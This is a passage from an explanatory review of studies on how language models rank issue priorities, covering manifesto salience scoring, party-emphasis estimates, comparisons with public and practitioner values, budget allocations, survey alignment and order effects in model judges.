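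The length of a manifesto doesn't seem to matter much. Benoit and Laver thought that parties might signal their priorities less clearly in longer manifestos, so they divided the 72 manifestos into four groups by length. The average correlations, from the shortest group to the longest, were 0.59, 0.55, 0.73 and 0.54. With 18 manifestos in each group, only a strong trend would have been visible.

### The planetary-defence control

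Benoit and Laver wanted Gemini to judge only the text of the manifesto, without adding what it had learned in training. As a check, they included planetary defence, meaning protection against asteroids and comets. Gemini describes this subject as important when asked about it in a chat, but no party was likely to have put it in a manifesto. Gemini scored it at zero and ranked it last every time, and Benoit and Laver conclude that this kind of contamination is not a concern.

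The control shows that Gemini doesn't give weight to an absent issue just because the issue matters in the world. It is much less informative about whether Gemini uses what it knows about the parties, because no party is known for its views on asteroids. Gemini could still recognize a green manifesto from the first page and raise its score for the environment, an issue that the text does discuss. This would bring its scores closer to those of the experts, who also rely on general knowledge, and the effect would be largest for the environment and immigration, where the correlations are highest.

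A stricter test would remove the names of parties and politicians, or cut every passage about immigration from a far-right manifesto and check whether the score falls to zero. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) has the same problem. Its three models scored manifestos from the 2024 European elections sentence by sentence, and a header on each batch named the party. Corti and Siraj told the models not to infer anything from the name, and they plan to repeat the test without the header.

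### What experts know and manifestos leave out

Even 0.63 is well below the 0.90 for positions. Benoit and Laver think the main reason is that parties have a stronger motive to be vague in their manifestos about priorities than about positions. A party that states its positions on defence and welfare may please supporters of both, but one that says which it would cut first will annoy some voters. Experts can infer unstated priorities and draw on what a party does in office, whereas Gemini had only the manifesto.

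As evidence, Benoit and Laver compare how the three sources divide the budget among issues. Gemini and the Manifesto Project's coders gave similar shares to each issue, and both gave economic and social policy more than the experts did. Benoit and Laver argue that since two very different readers of the same documents agree, the experts must be seeing something that isn't in the manifestos. Manifestos tend to cover all of economic and social policy at length and to state other commitments briefly.

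The researchers acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if Gemini simply gave more weight to issues that take up more space, which is what the coders' measure was designed to capture. No reader could recover a party's priorities if the text doesn't reveal them. But if the text reveals them through strong wording, headings or the order of chapters, and Gemini mostly responds to length, a better model or prompt could recover them more accurately.

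The draft's correlations don't show whether Gemini does more than count. Its correlations with the coders average 0.56 over five issues, from −0.07 for social policy to 0.87 for the environment. If Gemini only counted, they would probably be nearer 1, but the different definitions of social and economic policy would lower them either way. The column that should show how well the coders match the experts repeats Gemini's figures on all six issues, presumably by mistake. The claim that Gemini performs at about the level of human coders therefore rests mainly on the similar distributions.

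The answer format could also explain part of the gap between the experts and Gemini. The experts gave free ratings, which the researchers rescaled afterwards, while Gemini divided a budget. Free ratings bunch together, so rescaling them produces fairly equal shares. The next table shows the same effect in Gemini's own answers. The third column is calculated from the average free scores.

| Issue | Gemini's free score | Free score as a share | Gemini's budget |
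|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy | 9.53 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Social policy | 9.43 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Environment | 7.06 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| European Union | 6.47 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Decentralization | 5.80 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Immigration | 4.75 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Gemini's budget gives more weight to economic and social policy, and less to everything else, than its own free scores do. It differs from the experts' scores in the same way. An expert who agreed with Gemini perfectly but answered in the survey's format would therefore have produced a similar gap. This doesn't explain the modest correlations, which depend on differences between parties, but it weakens the argument from the distributions, at least until someone asks the experts to divide a budget too.

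Other research supports the idea that the source matters. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compares the Manifesto Project's coding with data on how the news media covered the parties. The two sources mostly gave similar positions but significantly different salience, especially for niche parties and for less prominent issues outside the economy. A language model's reading of manifestos cannot explain that difference.

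Corti and Siraj found the same contrast with models. For 25 parties, their panel's positions had a rank correlation with the experts' of 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. For salience, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.04. They scored how much each sentence was about the issue and averaged over the entire manifesto, so their measure is close to the share of the manifesto given to the issue. On the environment, it matched the experts less well than Gemini's reading of whole manifestos did, which may mean that Gemini's reading reflects more than length. This evidence is weak, because with 25 parties a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.7. The models also disagreed about relevance, with GPT-4o judging only 4% of the sentences to be about either issue, and Claude and Gemini around a quarter.

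The correlations of 0.63 and 0.90 are hard to compare directly because the two studies used different methods. Benoit and colleagues averaged the scores of three models. They also had the models score summaries, because skipping that stage gave much worse results in their trials. The salience study used one model and no summaries, though the model was newer, which may have made up for some of the difference. There is also no estimate of how closely two groups of experts would agree on how much parties care about an issue. If their ratings would correlate at only 0.75, then 0.63 is a fairly good result.

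### Ordering parties without placing them

Voters and journalists are likely to ask a model what a party cares about without giving it the manifesto. Benoit and Laver advise researchers against this because the answer, however plausible, can't be traced to a source. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested how well seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answer such questions.

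The researchers chose four large parties in Japan and four in South Korea, along with ten of the Manifesto Project's policy categories, such as environmental protection and welfare. As the reference standard, they used the share of each manifesto that coders had assigned to each category. They grouped these shares into four levels: not a priority (under 1% of the manifesto), minor emphasis (1–5%), moderate emphasis (5–10%) and major emphasis (over 10%). Although they refer to party positions, they measure how much a party emphasizes an issue, not whether it is for or against something.

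In one version of the task, the model placed a single party on this scale. In the other, it named which of the four parties emphasised the issue most and which emphasised it least. The researchers compared each result with the best score possible from giving the same answer every time. They left out one category, "economic goals", because it covers only general statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

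| Task | Models | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party, exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Place one party, within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models often identified which party cared most about an issue, but they placed parties less accurately than always answering "not a priority" would have. Ties inflate the scores in the second row, where a random guess would be right 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet answered that it didn't know in more than half of the placement questions, and these answers count as wrong. Excluding all such answers would raise the models' accuracy only to about 26%.

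The models mostly erred by rating issues too high. They called an issue a moderate or major priority 72% of the time, but only 34% of the cases were that high based on the coded shares. Because the models overrated issues fairly consistently, their placements still partly preserved the order of the parties. In the 36 cases where a model's own placements put one party on top, that party was the right one 53% of the time, compared with 60% when the model compared the parties directly. The difference could easily be due to chance.

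Attia and Chudziak think the models never learned the levels. Articles often say that one party cares more about welfare than its rivals, but they rarely give the percentage of its manifesto that deals with welfare. When they put the correct levels into the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6%. This shows that the models could use the labels and that the scoring worked, but a model could reach that accuracy by copying the levels from the prompt.

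A simpler explanation is still possible, which is that the words and the percentages don't match. The question offered levels such as "a core priority" and "a minor mention", but the researchers defined these levels by percentages. A party can regard defence as a core priority and still devote only 4% of its manifesto to it. A model that answered on that basis would always choose too high a level but still rank the parties correctly. The researchers concede that the models might have an estimate of emphasis that they fail to map onto the scale. Asking for a percentage directly, or stating the cut-offs in the prompt, would be an easy way to test this.

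The finding also applies to only eight parties in two countries, and to emphasis as coders measure it. But the studies that supplied models with the manifesto had similar results. Corti and Siraj found that models ordered parties on the environment much as experts did, but rated them 0.74 points greener on a scale from 0 to 5. The main result in Benoit and Laver is a correlation, which such shifts don't affect.

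This does not mean that models are better at comparisons in general, since pairwise choice was the worst of Gemini's four formats. Attia and Chudziak asked which of several parties cares most about one issue, a question that rivals, journalists and voters often discuss. Benoit and Laver instead asked which of two issues matters more to one party, and they note that politicians seldom say which does.

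## Whose priorities the models' rankings resemble

When a model reads a party's manifesto, it estimates the party's priorities. Researchers can also ask a model what matters most without naming anyone, then find the group of people whose answers are closest to the model's. They can't use an outcome or a handbook to determine who is right about such questions, so the result depends heavily on which groups they choose for the comparison.

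### Positions and priorities

Two people can want the same policy on an issue but disagree about how much it matters, or agree that it matters but want different policies. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, Democrats (37%) and Republicans (60%) both chose immigration most often as a problem they wanted the government to work on, although the two parties' voters want very different policies.

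Websites that advise people how to vote often use both kinds of information. They compare a voter's position on each issue, vᵢ, with a party's position, pᵢ, and weight the difference by how much the issue matters to the voter:

distance = Σ wᵢ |vᵢ − pᵢ|

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Flash as a voting adviser and gives it the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters as separate inputs. A voter's priorities can change which party is the best match even when the voter's positions stay the same. Suppose party A shares a voter's position on immigration but is two points away on climate, while party B shares the voter's position on climate but is two points away on immigration. If the voter gives immigration a weight of 0.8 and climate 0.2, the weighted distance is 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B. With the weights reversed, B is the better match.

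Most published comparisons of models with the public measure only positions on issues. *IssueBench* (2025), for example, measures which side models take when they help people write about political issues. On 17 of 20 issues, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, judges and voters. It found that models look moderate overall because their strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. Neither study shows which issues a model would consider most important.

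### The American public and AI practitioners

The most direct comparison of priorities is about which values AI systems should respect. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, gave models the questions from a 2022 survey of 607 people representative of the US population and 140 AI practitioners. They first tested 23 models for consistency, then focused on the eight most stable, including DeepSeek-V3, o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered every question 50 times, with the options in random order.

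In the first task, the models chose the five most important of 12 values. In the second, they rated the importance of values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. In the third, they resolved conflicts between values, such as whether to protect privacy even if performance suffers. The table shows the average rank correlation between the eight models and each group, calculated from the published figures.

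| Task | US sample | AI practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Choose five of 12 values | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Rate importance in four settings | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Resolve conflicts between values | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Yamani and colleagues conclude that models are generally closer to practitioners than to the public. The averages support this only for the first task. In the second, five models were closer to the practitioners and three to the public, and the averages were almost equal. In the third, practitioners and the public agreed so closely that a model could hardly match one without matching the other.

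Even in the first task, much of the gap comes from the models picking fairness rather than performance. They almost always picked fairness, safety, transparency, accountability and privacy, which were also the practitioners' top five. The public's top five had performance, ranked second, in place of fairness. A model that picked the practitioners' five values in every run, and no others, would have a rank correlation of 0.86 with the practitioners and at most 0.66 with the public. Picking fairness rather than performance could therefore account for about 0.2 of the observed gap of 0.32.

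The researchers suggest that developers' values enter models through the training data or through feedback from skilled annotators. Alternatively, practitioners and models may both have learned from the same published guidelines on AI ethics, which emphasize fairness and transparency. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models' priorities also changed with the task. They never put performance in their top five, but rated it highest of all the values in the second task. They put safety in their top five in 98% of runs, but gave it the second-lowest ratings there. This is partly because the second task specified a setting, and models gave safety little weight in marketing and streaming. Both groups of people rated privacy highest.

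### From abstract values to software requirements

Yamani and colleagues added a fourth task to test whether models act on the values they choose. The models ranked requirements for four pieces of software: a glucose monitor for people with diabetes, a tool that predicts credit card defaults, one that predicts the success of music playlists, and one that places advertisements. Each requirement stood for one of six values. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the models tested, wrote the requirements from descriptions of real applications, and the researchers edited them.

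The models mostly preferred fairness and privacy to performance when values conflicted in the abstract. But when they ranked requirements, they put performance first or second in three of the four settings, and they gave fairness less priority than before. In marketing and streaming, most of the models gave the safety requirements high priority even though they had not rated safety extremely important.

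The paper reports that 78% of the values kept roughly the same rank, within two places, between the rating task and the requirements task. If the two rankings of six values were unrelated, a value would still stay within two places 67% of the time and keep its exact rank 17% of the time. In the models' rankings, values kept their exact rank 17.7% of the time. The models' abstract ratings therefore revealed little about how they would rank the requirements.

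This doesn't necessarily make the models inconsistent. A glucose monitor that gives wrong readings is useless no matter how fair it is, so someone who considers fairness the more important value could still rank accurate readings first. No people ranked the requirements, so the study can't show whether the public or practitioners would have shifted in the same way.

Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, found a similar mismatch between models' ratings and their decisions. They asked five models whether sustainability or AI was the more important transformation, then had each divide a million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising. Of the five, DeepSeek rated sustainability highest but gave it the smallest share of the money, 54%. Llama gave it the second-lowest rating but the largest share, 73%. All five models favoured the greener supply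 chain, but that may reflect their view of advertising more than their view of AI. The 105 people in the study's human baseline answered different questions.

### Agreement among models and with 376 people

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, asked 11 models an open-ended question about what an AI system needs to function well, and sorted the qualities they mentioned into six themes. Eleven models, from largely the same developers, then ranked the themes 20 times each. Every model put agency, the capacity to set and pursue its own goals, last in every run.

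The researchers measured agreement on the other five themes with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters give the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. W was 0.717, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of models. This figure comes from the 11 models, although the paper's title mentions 75. On average, the models ranked ethics and responsibility first, followed by social good and performance, with adaptive capacity and relational integration (building trust and working well with users) lower down.

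The 75 models rated two statements about each theme from 0 to 10, as did 376 US residents recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The table gives the average ratings.

| Theme | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
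| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

Lau and colleagues report that most models reproduced the human order of values but exaggerated the differences. In the averages, this agreement is almost entirely about agency. The correlation between the human and model averages is 0.98 with agency included and 0.04 without it. Of the other five values, people rated adaptive capacity highest and performance lowest, while the models rated performance above adaptive capacity. The 0.04 is imprecise because some of the human averages are too close together to order with confidence.

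To compare individual models with the human average, the researchers first subtracted each rater's overall mean, so that generous raters would not look different just because of their generosity. They then multiplied two quantities:

fidelity = *r* × 1/(1 + RMSE)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, and RMSE is the typical size of the remaining difference. For the averages in the table, *r* is 0.98 and the RMSE is 1.56, which gives a fidelity of 0.38. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, scored highest, at 0.575, and GPT-5 scored 0.296.

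This does not show that older models' priorities are closer to people's. On average, people rated the other five themes 3.5 points higher than agency. In the lowest-scoring quarter of the models, the gap was 8.9 points, but their average correlation with the human ratings was still 0.93. Most of these models scored low because they gave ratings at the ends of the scale.

Of the 75 models, 56 scored above the median person, which is not surprising because the standard is an average of many people. The instructions also differed, with people answering "as an AI user" and models "as an AI model". A model's low rating for agency could reflect how developers train it to describe itself, while a person's could reflect worry about machines that act on their own.

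### Dividing the social budgets of Spain and Germany

A model can rate every abstract quality as important, but when it divides a fixed budget, giving more to one area leaves less for the others. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide a national social budget among 12 areas containing 72 spending lines. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems.

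The researchers compared the results with approximate shares of European social spending. Pensions received 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, about a third of their actual share of 40–45%. Housing received about four times its actual share, and employment twice its share.

The comparison exaggerates the shortfall for pensions because the reference shares cover a narrower set of programmes. The models' budgets also had to cover education, justice, the environment and other areas that the reference leaves out, which took about 40% of the money. The next table therefore also shows how the models and the reference divide spending among just the five areas they share, using the midpoints of the reference ranges. The last column shows what each area would get if a model divided the whole budget evenly among the 72 lines.

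| Area | Reference | Models | Reference, five areas | Models, five areas | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% | 49% | 26% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 32% | 31% | 15.3% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 5.9% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 6% | 19% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 9.7% |

(The models' figures for pensions and housing are for Spain.)

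On the narrower comparison, pensions get about half their actual share instead of a third, and health and family spending match the reference. Housing gets about six times its actual share, an even larger excess than before.

The models' averages are closer to the even split than to the reference in all five areas. Pensions had five lines and housing had seven, so a model that spread money fairly evenly across the lines would underfund pensions and overfund housing whatever its priorities. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain, barely more than the even split. Claude gave them 25.6%, with little variation between runs, so it clearly wasn't just dividing the money evenly. Repeating the test with ten lines for pensions and two for housing would show how much the number of lines affects the results.

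Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are more prominent than pensions. But the models may have been responding to the prompts, which mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28% for Spain, and housing shortages for Germany. Both prompts also mentioned an ageing population, though, and the models still gave pensions far less than their actual share. Repeating the test without the list of problems would help to separate the effect of the prompt from what the models learned in training.

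The developer's country did not predict the allocations. Claude, made by an American company, and DeepSeek, made by a Chinese one, were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. Most of the models also changed their allocations little between the two countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided both budgets in nearly the same way. Claude put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany, and Grok allocated somewhat more to migration in Germany, where the prompt mentioned more than two million refugees.

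### Actual budgets and what citizens want

Even a precise match with actual budgets would not show that a model shares citizens' priorities. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán say that public opinion is not their concern, and they attribute the size of pension and health spending partly to commitments built up over decades. A government that owes pensions to millions of people has to pay them whether or not voters consider pensions the most pressing issue. Spending also depends on how much each policy costs. Treating an illness can be expensive without being a higher priority than preventing it, and a government can help tenants through rent regulation, which costs little.

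Budgets still reveal something about people's priorities. Voters can punish a government that cuts pensions, so continued high spending on pensions suggests that many people value them. But voters choose between parties rather than individual spending items, and some groups have more political influence than others.

The item that deserves the most money may also differ from the one that deserves the next euro. A citizen might want pensions to remain the largest item in the budget but any extra money to go to housing. Asked about the country's priorities, this person would say housing, even though their ideal budget might raise its share only from 2% to 3%. The models were dividing the whole budget, so giving housing 8.7% would be a drastic change if a government carried it out. It would be less surprising as an indication of where a country should do more.

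A fairer test would give a representative sample of Spaniards and Germans the same budget, list and description of the country that the models received. People might also spread the money more evenly than governments do. If so, the models' allocations could be close to the public's even if they differ greatly from the government's. A useful second question would ask both people and models how they would change the current budget, since both would then start from the same information about government spending.

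### Opinion surveys in the United States and other countries

Large surveys have better samples than any study so far in this section, but most of their questions are about opinions rather than priorities. Comparing models with survey respondents began with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, and used it to compare nine early models with the US public and 60 groups within it.

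Their measure compares how answers are distributed over the options:

alignment = 1 − *W*/(N − 1)

*N* is the number of options. *W*, the Wasserstein distance (unrelated to Kendall's W), is the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always picks the next option, *W* is 1 and the score is 0.67. Later studies use the same measure, averaged over all the questions.

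Santurkar and colleagues found that the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The models poorly matched the views of some groups, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. These models are now obsolete, and the study measured opinions rather than priorities, but it established the practice of asking which people a model resembles instead of whether it resembles people in general.

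*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) extended the comparison to 66 countries and regions with 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model stated what percentage of answers each option should get. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89) and furthest from Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79). It was not especially close to China, although a Chinese company developed it.

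The gap between 0.79 and 0.90 matters more than it may seem, because even an uninformative answer gets a high score. If people split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% over four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model's resemblance to a country also depends partly on the language of the questions. Asking them in Chinese instead of English raised the average score for China from 0.81 to 0.84.

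In one of the survey's questions, quoted in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), respondents rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a democracy. This measures absolute importance. The survey's six items on post-materialism come closer to measuring salience because respondents choose which goals their country should put first, such as economic growth or giving people more say.

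The published scores can't show how closely models match people on these six items because they average across many questions. If all six were among the 144 questions Liu and colleagues used, getting them completely wrong would lower a model's average only from 0.86 to about 0.82. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia also combined many kinds of question when they tested five older models. They found that GPT-3.5 was closest to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries and that BLOOM, a multilingual model, was least close. The survey's individual answers are public, so researchers could compute separate scores for the items on national goals without running a new survey.

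### The "most important problem" question

Pollsters commonly measure the public's priorities by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. No published study appears to have compared models' answers to this question with those of a representative sample.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put the question to 43 models, along with other survey items. It told them to answer for an American setting but didn't ask them to play a particular kind of voter. It used the question to study how models engage with less divisive topics, and the design it describes doesn't compare their answers with the shares of respondents who named each problem. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models to rank the ten issues that mattered most to voters. Like the estimates of parties' priorities, this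 task tests whether a model can identify other people's priorities, not whether its own answers match them.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Damião, Almeida and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Copilot questions such as which issues a voter should care about most (*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, 2026). They used polls to classify each issue the models raised by whether it mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. Copilot leaned slightly towards issues that matter much more to Democrats, but the difference was not significant. The paper also reports that issues of interest mostly to Republicans appeared almost twice as often as those of interest mostly to Democrats. This result appears to be for ChatGPT.

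ChatGPT's priorities appear to lean Republican, whereas *IssueBench* found that models' positions lean Democratic. Both could be true, since a model could share one party's positions and emphasize the other party's issues. However, the evidence on priorities is weak. It comes from 77 answers, and the polls class the economy as more important to Republicans, so a model that mentions the economy first, as many Democrats would, looks more Republican. When Damião and colleagues left out the economy, the Republican skew in Google's search results, which was much larger than ChatGPT's, fell from 83% to 62%.

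The December 2025 poll by AP-NORC shows what a direct test would need. It asked 1,146 adults which problems they would like the government to work on in 2026 and let them list up to five in their own words. These were the ten most common answers:

| Problem | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Immigration | 44% |
| The economy in general | 22% |
| Health care reform | 21% |
| Personal finances and cost of living | 18% |
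| Inflation | 17% |
| Housing costs | 17% |
| Education and student debt | 16% |
| Poverty, hunger and homelessness | 14% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 14% |
| Taxes | 13% |

A model should get the same open question as the people AP-NORC polled, since a list of options would suggest problems that it might not have mentioned. Researchers should also sort its answers into the same categories, using software and having a person check the results, as AP-NORC did. The choice of categories affects which problems appear to matter most. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people naming inflation fell from 29% to 17%, while the share naming the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Many people may have had the same worry and described it differently.

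The poll measures what share of people name each problem, but a single answer from a model only lists problems. Asking repeatedly may not solve this, because a model can give nearly the same five problems every time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) notes that models' simulated poll answers can vary less than people's. If a model named immigration every time, its rate of 100% would be far from the public's 44%, even if it ranked the problems in the same order.

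One could instead count how many problems on the model's list also appear on a randomly chosen respondent's list. The expected number is the sum of the shares of respondents who name each of the model's problems. The best possible list of five from the table would therefore match 1.22 problems on average (0.44 + 0.22 + 0.21 + 0.18 + 0.17). Two randomly chosen Americans would have about half a problem in common on average, based on the sum of the squared shares. A model that matched people on one problem out of five would thus be close to the maximum and would agree with people more than they agree with one another. These numbers are low partly because some respondents name fewer than five problems.

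The model's information also has to be as recent as the poll. The share naming abortion or women's rights fell from 16% to 4% in a year, and the share naming the environment fell from 21% to 12%. A model whose training data ends in 2024 could share the public's priorities from that year and so disagree with a poll from December 2025. Giving it recent news would help, but that news should exclude the poll itself, or the model could simply repeat the results.

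Researchers would need to focus on problems that divide the groups to find out whose priorities a model shares. The environment (named by 22% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans) and crime (5% and 22%) separate the two parties well. Immigration separates Republicans (60%) from Democrats (37%), but not Democrats from independents (32%), because the 5-point gap is smaller than the margin of error for either group (6.0 points for Democrats and 9.1 for independents). If a model named only immigration, the economy and health care, researchers would learn little about which party's voters it resembles, since all three are common answers in both parties.

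## How order, length and wording change a model's ranking

A model's ranking often changes considerably when researchers reorder the list or rephrase the question. Researchers can say whose priorities a model shares only if its ranking stays much the same under such changes. Most measurements of these effects come from studies in which models judge the quality of written answers. Fewer come from studies in which models rank items by urgency, seriousness or priority, though these are a better guide to judgments of importance.

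### Swapping a pair

The simplest test for order effects is to show a model two items, record its choice, and then show it the same items in the opposite order. A model that judges by content picks the same item twice. If it picks the item in the same position both times, something other than content decided at least one of the answers.

According to *DIAL* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that models judging answers favour certain positions and longer texts, and Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping two answers can reverse the verdict. Newer models still do this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. A judge choosing at random would contradict itself half the time, or two-thirds of the time if ties were allowed, so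 Llama must have favoured one position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared responses that contained advertising. The average error after a swap was 31%, and the most stable model's was 24%.

The preferred position depends on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorts the contradictions of three models that compared summaries:

| Model | Contradictions | First both times | Second both times | Other |
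|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Random errors should favor the first and second positions about equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never chose the first position both times, so its contradictions come mainly from a preference for whichever item comes last. DeepSeek's contradictions look much more like random error.

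In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the swap to a ranking by seriousness. Five models chose the morally worse of two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, so a full set had 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets, from severe to mild violations, and presented every pair in both orders. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they did not need to repeat the prompts.

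Reversing the pairs changed the ranking in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. Two nearly tied items trading places is enough to change a ranking of seven, but some changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care first with one order and sixth with the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same ranking in both orders for three of its six sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, and the study left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide the probabilities the study needed.

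Other tests found much smaller effects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which included moral questions, found that listing an answer first made recent models an average of about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it. But the order effect reached 23 points for gpt-5-mini with one yes/no wording.

*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) had models compare each patient with reference patients to judge who was at greater risk of dying in intensive care. Always listing the reference patient first, instead of shuffling the two, changed the accuracy of the final ranking by about 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The individual answers may still have depended on the order. If the reference patient always comes first, a preference for the first position pushes every comparison the same way, which can leave the patients' ranking unchanged.

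An order effect may also mean that a model considers two items equally important. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose between equally good options fall back on "always the first" or "always the second". Position would then matter mainly in near-ties, where it does little harm. Researchers can check this by allowing ties, or by testing whether models still contradict themselves when the order is swapped between items that differ greatly in importance.

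### A worked example with 20 items

A set of 20 items has 190 pairs, which makes 380 prompts with both orders. Suppose a model gives these answers:

| Answers to the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same item both times | 130 |
| First-listed item both times | 45 |
| Second-listed item both times | 15 |

Reversing the order of the two items changed the model's choice in 60 of the 190 pairs, or 32%. The model chose the first-listed item both times in 45 of these pairs and the second-listed item both times in 15, so its net preference for the first position is (45 − 15)/190, or 0.16. Counting prompts gives the same figure, since the model chose the first-listed item in 220 of the 380 prompts and the second-listed item in 160.

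The 32% includes contradictions caused by random wavering and by a preference for the first position, and the net preference helps to separate the two. If the model only wavered, the 60 contradictions should split about 30 to 30, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Wavering should add about as many pairs to the row above as the 15 in the last row. As a rough estimate, it therefore explains about 30 contradictions, and the preference for the first position explains the other 30.

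To check this estimate, the researcher can resend the 190 prompts in one order, unchanged. If the model's answers vary only at random, they will change as often on a repeat as on a swap. If about 30 answers change on the repeat, the estimate holds. If none change, the answers don't vary at random, and the 15 pairs need another explanation, such as a preference for the second position with certain kinds of item.

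The average of 0.16 also understates how much position matters in close cases, because it includes clear cases, where position doesn't change the choice. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the net preference for two items of equal merit. In its data, one DeepSeek model chose the first-listed answer in over 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs.

### Shuffling a list

When a model sees all 20 items at once, two orders are no longer enough, because each item can appear in any of 20 positions. A researcher can rotate the list one step at a time, so that 20 prompts put each item in each position once. These rotations leave each item with nearly the same neighbours, so it helps to rotate the reversed list as well.

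*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) uses a design close to this one. Every day for 30 days, five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions on the United States, from −5 to +5. Vasilyev shuffled the list each day and ran it twice in the same order, so the gap between the two runs measures noise. Any extra gap between consecutive days measures the combined effect of the new order and one day of change in the world or the chatbot.

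Scores from two runs of the same list differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days' lists differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the reshuffled order, since a day of news should hardly affect how a chatbot scores a decision made years ago. Switching to another chatbot usually made a larger difference, of 0.67 to 0.88 points. How far an action moved in the list mattered little, and the scores showed no clear bias toward early or late places.

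An average shift of 0.1 points can still decide which of two nearly equal items comes first. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled up to 20 options in classification tasks, where the model picks one label. The answer changed more often when there were more options and when the model was less certain. The order mostly affected which of the model's few highest-ranked options it picked. If models rank importance the same way, shuffling a list will rarely move a trivial item to the top. It will more often change which of three serious items comes first, and readers of a short list notice that change.

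### Padding a description

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview, describes how model judges tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text is irrelevant or repetitive. A padding test checks whether length also affects how models rank importance. The researcher lengthens an item's description without adding facts and sees whether its rank rises.

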